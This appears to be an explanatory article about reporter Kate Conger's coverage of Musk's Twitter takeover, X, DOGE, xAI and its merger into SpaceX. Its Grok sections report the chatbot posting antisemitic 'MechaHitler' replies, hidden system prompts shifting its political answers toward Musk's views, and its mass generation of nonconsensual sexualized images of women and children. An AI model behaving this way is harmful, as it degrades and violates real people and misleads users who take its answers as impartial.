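Musk's deadline was November 7, the day before the midterm elections. An FBI agent asked Twitter whether impostors posing as officials would be able to get verified. Musk promised a separate "official" badge for important government accounts but later dropped it. Two days before the vote, Crawford asked him privately whether he wanted to take the blame for the outcome. Musk had not realized the election was so close, and agreed to wait until November 9. Crawford had found that he listened to criticism when they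 were alone but not in front of a group.

On launch day, while Musk was out of the room, the lawyer Christian Dowell told colleagues that a harasser with a badge might send armed police to someone's home. "Somebody could die, actually," he said. Musk predicted that impostors would arrive in a wave like a "zombie attack". When an engineer asked what would make him restore some distinction between accounts, Musk said death or serious injury, or at least something beyond "annoyance or mild confusion".

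More than 78,000 people had signed up for Blue by evening. One posed as Nintendo and posted an image of Mario raising his middle finger. Another posed as the Arizona candidate Kari Lake and conceded her election while officials were still counting votes. An account posing as Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and the post stayed up for six hours. The drug company's shares fell more than 5 percent, though the post may not have been the reason. Musk found some of the impostors funny until advertisers began to call on November 10. Nike's executives threatened never to advertise on Twitter again. That afternoon Musk told an engineer to turn Blue off, and he brought it back a month later.

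Mac and Conger base most of these scenes on the accounts of two or three people who were present, and some on emails they saw. Isaacson's account, which is much friendlier to Musk, supports them on the main point. Platformer concluded from it, in *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography*, that Musk knew the launch was going to be a disaster.

The subscription also made little financial sense. At $8 a month, 78,000 subscribers would bring in about $7.5 million a year, while interest on the debt Musk had placed on the company cost more than $1 billion a year. He would have needed over ten million subscribers just to cover the interest. Meanwhile, he was endangering advertising, which supplied 90 percent of revenue. Mac said in September 2024 that subscriptions were earning tens of millions of dollars, while investors had seen a pitch that projected hundreds of millions of subscribers.

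### What reviewers made of it

Reviews of *Character Limit* were mostly favorable, particularly about the reporting. James Ball of The Guardian admired the authors' "astonishing ability to take the reader into almost every room that mattered", and Zack Ruskin of The Washington Post called the book "riveting". Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review. In *How Elon Musk killed Twitter*, Dunn (2024) judged Musk more harshly than the authors do, describing the Musk of the book as "thick as a carpenter's thumb". Conger told Fresh Air that Musk's engineering achievements were "pretty undeniable".

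Kathryn B. Carpenter, a historian of science, found the book gripping but its notes frustrating. In Contingent Magazine's *The Golden Ticket*, she complained that the notes cite tweets, court records and published work but not the interviews, so readers often can't tell how the authors know what happened in private. She accepted that sources had good reason to fear Musk. However, the newspaper excerpt often gives the number of unnamed people who described a scene, which shows that the book could have disclosed more about its sources.

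Her larger objection is that the book explains too much by Musk's personality and so falls into a "great man theory of history". She wanted to know how banking, weak regulation and extreme wealth had let one person do this. Lamb, in *‘Let That Sink In!’*, similarly criticized the book's "narrative insularity", in which a pandemic or a war matters only for its effect on Twitter. He added that Musk's companies had received billions of dollars in government support, which the book barely mentions.

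Mac has described the book as partly "an examination of wealth inequality", a subject Carpenter thought it only glanced at. Conger told McBrien that she and Mac had wanted a character-driven book that people would still read years later. This approach has a drawback, because Musk's temperament explains the white badge very well but doesn't by itself explain why banks lent him $13 billion. According to Dunn, the banks accepted a forecast that revenue would rise from $5 billion to $26.4 billion by 2028, apparently because it came from Musk. The loan therefore depended on the lenders' judgment as well as his character.

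### Did Musk destroy Twitter?

Twitter was doing badly as a business when the book came out. According to Friedell, ad sales fell 80 percent in Musk's first month. Mac put the company's internal valuation at about $19 billion, compared with the $44 billion Musk had paid, and some of its investors later valued it at under $10 billion. Conger said that advertisers who came back usually spent less than before.

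Twitter kept running after Musk cut about three-quarters of the staff, though many people had expected it to collapse. Conger acknowledged to Semafor that the core product was "still chugging along", while search, advertising transparency and the sales operation had broken down. Agrawal and Musk had both thought the company was overstaffed. Events seem to support that view, but not the scale of Musk's cuts.

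X also had political uses that its valuation doesn't reflect. Musk became its most followed user, and engineers added code that labeled his posts so that more people would see them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal set up new accounts that engaged only with subjects such as cooking and sport, but X filled their feeds with politics. Musk gave Donald Trump's campaign almost $300 million and interviewed Trump on the site, which had banned him in 2021.

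Isaacson reports that in 2022, when Musk's teenage children asked why he was buying Twitter, he replied, "How else are we going to get Trump elected in 2024?" Isaacson took this for a joke. If it was a plan, the purchase succeeded and the subtitle of "Character Limit" looks naive, but Musk's later behavior makes a plan unlikely. As late as 2023 he was saying that Trump should not run again, and he hosted the launch of Ron DeSantis's rival campaign. Musk did gain politically from buying Twitter, but he seems to have discovered that benefit only after the purchase.

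The subtitle's claim that Musk "destroyed" Twitter is most defensible if it means that he changed what kind of place it was. "It is X now," Mac told McBrien, "a completely different platform." *The Great Sysop* (Magalhães, Keller and Gorwa, 2025) supports that reading. It examined more than 1,500 events in Twitter's change from a mainstream platform to one aligned with the far right, and found that Musk had concentrated power in his own hands and used the moderation system to enforce his own ideology. Since that system still worked, though for different ends, "destroyed" is too strong for the platform as a whole, but it is fair for the rules and the advertising business Musk inherited.

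### Conger's own views in late 2024

Conger was less willing than Mac to dismiss X. When Darcy asked them both whether X's role in the global conversation had shrunk, she answered, "I actually don't think so," and pointed to the false rumor that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, which had just spread widely on X. Mac said in the same interview that X no longer dominated the conversation "among the right people". He has also compared it to Yahoo Mail, which some people still use but few newcomers join.

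After the election, Conger told the Reuters Institute in *These reporters wrote a book on Musk's Twitter takeover* that X was "still the primary hub for immediacy in news", although other platforms were beginning to take its place. She thought a chronological feed gave X an advantage when news was breaking, and saw the same promise in Bluesky.

She also warned reporters that a check mark no longer meant that information was real, and said that a verified account was often spreading "a conspiracy theory, a hoax". In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that selling verification deceived users.

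Her argument about incitement is harder to assess. She said that old Twitter would have tried to remove some posts that feed violence, and that X now let them reach a large audience, which was "really dangerous". Her examples were the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the storming of Brazil's Congress in January 2023 and the British riots of 2024. The first happened while the old management and its moderators were still in place, so it shows that online speech can contribute to violence, but not that Musk's changes made violence more likely. The British case fits her argument better, because X had readmitted the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, who Mac said had pushed much of the rhetoric around the unrest.

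X had by then sued several of its critics. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, which had both criticized it over hate speech and misinformation. Later that year the center reported that X had left up 86 percent of 300 posts flagged as hate speech. In August 2024 X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group. Conger said such suits have "a chilling effect on other potential critics", who may keep their findings to themselves. A judge had dismissed the case against the center in March 2024, but the cost of a lawsuit can deter people even when X loses. The advertisers' federation closed the alliance within days of being sued, citing the drain on its resources. The wider effect Conger described is plausible but unmeasured, because no one can count the studies that researchers decided not to publish.

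In September Conger told McBrien that Musk would try to use X for "its maximum political influence" in the election, and he did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which was in litigation with X, counted nearly 1.2 billion views of his false or misleading posts about the election, though view counts don't measure the posts' effect on votes.

After Trump won, she said Musk might position X "almost as the press secretary of the Trump presidency". This proved about half right. In 2025 Musk used X to announce and defend his cuts to the federal government, including the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency, but Trump still posted mainly on Truth Social, which he partly owns.

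## Musk in government, Grok and xAI, 2025 and 2026

By the time Elon Musk went to Washington in January 2025 to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Conger and Mac had written a book about how he cuts costs. Conger saw the same methods at DOGE. At Twitter, Musk had relied on Steve Davis, who runs Musk's tunneling business, the Boring Company, and later helped run DOGE. Davis favored "zero-based budgeting", in which someone has to justify every dollar, whatever the company spent the year before. That January, federal employees received a resignation offer with the subject line "Fork in the Road", almost the same one Musk had used with Twitter's staff.

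Musk behaved similarly at Twitter and in government, but his powers were different. He owned Twitter, so he could stop paying its bills and let the creditors sue. In the federal government, Congress decides what to spend, and civil service law protects many employees. DOGE's cuts therefore raised the question of whether Musk had the authority to make them, which his cuts at Twitter had not. In *Musk in the Trump 2.0 Era with Kate Conger*, an episode of Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?*, Conger discussed his growing political influence, his record at X and the Securities and Exchange Commission's lawsuit against him.

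Musk left DOGE in May and turned to xAI, which had merged with X two months earlier. He was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. He pushed for a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent using the company's chatbot, Grok. The merger also joined the two halves of Conger's beat, since Grok has its own account on X and publicly answers users there.

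### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X began praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Conger covered the episode for the Times, including xAI's apology and its explanation that a software update had accidentally restored old instructions.

The company said it had found the cause through "ablations", tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to work out the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. These could go wrong together because a chatbot that copies the tone of the posts it answers will also copy the tone of neo-Nazi posts.

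An accident can explain only part of what happened. By July 6 xAI had also told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The company withdrew this deliberate change on the day of the Hitler posts, but a week later, on July 15, it brought back earlier instructions that again allowed such answers.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by the posts. He told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet, and the models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. If he is right, xAI could not have known exactly what its new wording would do, but it could have tested it before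 using it in public. xAI had also had a warning in May, when Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa after an employee changed its instructions without permission.

None of this put off the Pentagon. On July 14 it announced a $200 million contract with xAI for military AI.

### How the instructions changed Grok's politics

That September the Times published "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image", a study of thousands of Grok's answers. Conger presented it in October on the radio program Here & Now (New England Public Media, 2025). In one example, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and the answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own causes.

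An anecdote like that could be a fluke, since chatbots often give different answers to the same question. For the study, the reporters therefore used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. They sent them to Grok through xAI's programming interface, along with the system prompts the company had used on different dates. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the prompts, though it would miss any change xAI made by retraining the model.

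By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Those shifts to the left would have run counter to any effort by xAI to move Grok to the right. The Decoder leaves them out, reporting only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics.

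Grok's answers could change within days. On July 8 it answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it answered that there are two and called the earlier idea "subjective fluff". Its answer also changed on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 instructions, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June it told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the July instructions, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. This did not contradict the June answer, which was about deaths rather than the number of incidents.

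The best evidence that the instructions caused the slant comes from a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without them. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". The study shows that a few lines of text, which most users never see, could change answers that millions of people take to be impartial. It doesn't settle which version was more truthful.

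### Counting the images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman pictured. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Fatimah (2026) noted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account soon admitted "lapses in safeguards". However, a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers knew. Conger was the guest when Hard Fork, the Times's technology podcast, covered the images in the episode *Grok's Undressing Scandal*.

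Reporters and researchers had many examples but no reliable total until January 22, when Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. According to Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before Musk's posts. A chart in the syndicated version, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, shows a peak of nearly 600,000 a day.

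To estimate how many of these were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models. One detected images that contained women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The article links to Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in pictures from a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation tool. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, or about 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women.

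The sample was large, about one image in eight, so chance hardly affects the result. But the article does not say how the reporters chose the 525,000 images or how often the manual check found a mistake. It also applies a share measured over seven days to a nine-day period. The two extra days, when the surge was starting and when X first restricted it, may not have been typical.

### Why the rival estimate was higher

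The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, published its own estimate the same day. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center classified 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65 percent, as sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712 images.

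Scaling up the 101 sexualized images of children in the sample in the same way gives 23,338. This figure is much less certain than it looks, because sampling error alone could easily move the count of 101 by 20 in either direction. That gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes in judging age. The sampling error on the 65 percent is less than one percentage point.

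The center's total is about 1.2 million higher than the Times's. The center's longer period explains little of the difference, because it added only about 200,000 images. Most of the difference is because the Times counted only women, while the center counted everyone. Almost two million of the center's three million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, only about a tenth more than the Times found. The center's definition may explain the rest. It included anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions or covered in suggestive fluid, and the Times called its own estimate conservative.

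A third study gives some support to both. On January 5, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53 percent of some 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43 percent of the images showed women in minimal attire, very close to the Times's 41 percent and to the center's share for women. Most of the images came from the last week of December, before the surge, so the proportion seems to have stayed about the same while the volume grew. However, all three studies relied on AI classifiers, which could make the same mistakes.

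The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok for 24 hours and found a much higher share of sexualized images, 85 percent, TechSpot reported. She counted about 6,700 of them an hour, which implies fewer than 200,000 images a day in all. That is well under half of the daily average in the Times's data, so she probably captured only part of what Grok was posting.

Classifiers can recognize a woman in a bikini, but they can't tell whether she is real or whether she asked for the picture herself. The Times had good evidence that many of the women had not asked. One wrote "Immediately delete this" under an altered image of herself. The figure of 1.8 million is an estimate of sexualized images of women, so the number made without permission must be lower by some unknown amount.

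The same caution applies to the article's comparison with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual material. The forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 40 times as many items in nine days, but many were single pictures of women in swimwear rather than sexual videos. The article's stronger point is that anyone could use Grok without special software or skill, and that it posted the results publicly, where the woman and her followers could see them.

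### What X restricted and what it left open

X had acted before the investigation came out. On January 8 it limited Grok's image generation to users who paid for certain features, which sharply reduced the number of images. Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress strangers in images. On January 14 X announced that nobody would be able to prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

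Conger and her colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The larger gap was that the rules did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people. In June 2026 people were still using Grok to make and host sexualized deepfakes.

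Neither X nor xAI answered the reporters' questions. X had said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. A spokesperson had earlier said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. This makes users responsible, which is reasonable for a site that only hosts their pictures but less so for a company whose software makes the pictures and whose account posts them. On January 6, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, had celebrated the highest engagement in the site's history without mentioning the images.

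Musk said on January 14 that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The center's figures do not contradict that, because its definition included children in underwear or swimwear, but he addressed only the narrowest version of the complaint.

Most of the official response also came before the article, so Conger and her colleagues did not start it. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were already investigating. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia blocked it on January 11, but both had restored access by February 1. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14.

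The article added a measure of scale that did not depend on an advocacy group in litigation with X. On January 23, the day after it appeared, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing such images, and on January 26 the European Union announced an investigation. The House Judiciary Committee's documents for a February 4 meeting include the article's full text.

The legal consequences continued through the year. French police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April. In March, three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok had violated the country's privacy law.

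### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Conger had also covered xAI's business, including the $6 billion it raised from investors in December 2024. On February 2, 2026, eleven days after the image investigation, she, Mac, Maureen Farrell and Rob Copeland reported in the Times that Musk was merging xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company.

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. That gave them a fifth of the combined company. Musk said he made the deal because AI would soon need more computing power than anyone could supply on the ground, so SpaceX would put data centers in orbit. Condon and O'Brien (2026) quote him in their title, *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*.

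Another, plainer reason for the merger was xAI's operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted xAI with SpaceX, which had lucrative government contracts and few credible competitors. The Nation (2026) objected that SpaceX paid by issuing $250 billion in new shares, which diluted its existing shareholders, and that Musk keeps raising the value of his companies by selling them to each other. SpaceX's valuation had risen from $800 billion to $1 trillion in under two months.

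The objection about self-dealing is sound, since Musk was in effect on both sides of the sale, but the shareholders did not obviously lose by it. Investors valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it went public in June. The company by then included Twitter, which had passed from Musk to xAI to SpaceX in less than four years, and had taken on the lawsuits over Grok's images.

xAI fared less well as an AI developer. By the end of March, all eleven researchers who founded it with Musk had left. Musk announced in May that it would stop operating as a separate company, and SpaceX later renamed it twice. By November, SpaceX was renting data center capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google. Musk reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*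 (2026).

### Her own views on AI

Conger's 2026 biography for NLGJA, an association of LGBTQ journalists, lists "the use of artificial intelligence in society and war" among her subjects. She does not appear to have said publicly how dangerous she thinks advanced AI is or how governments should regulate it, which is normal for a news reporter. The closest she has come is probably her 2018 criticism of how Google defended Project Maven, but that was a judgment about one company's excuse, and she has offered no general position on military AI.
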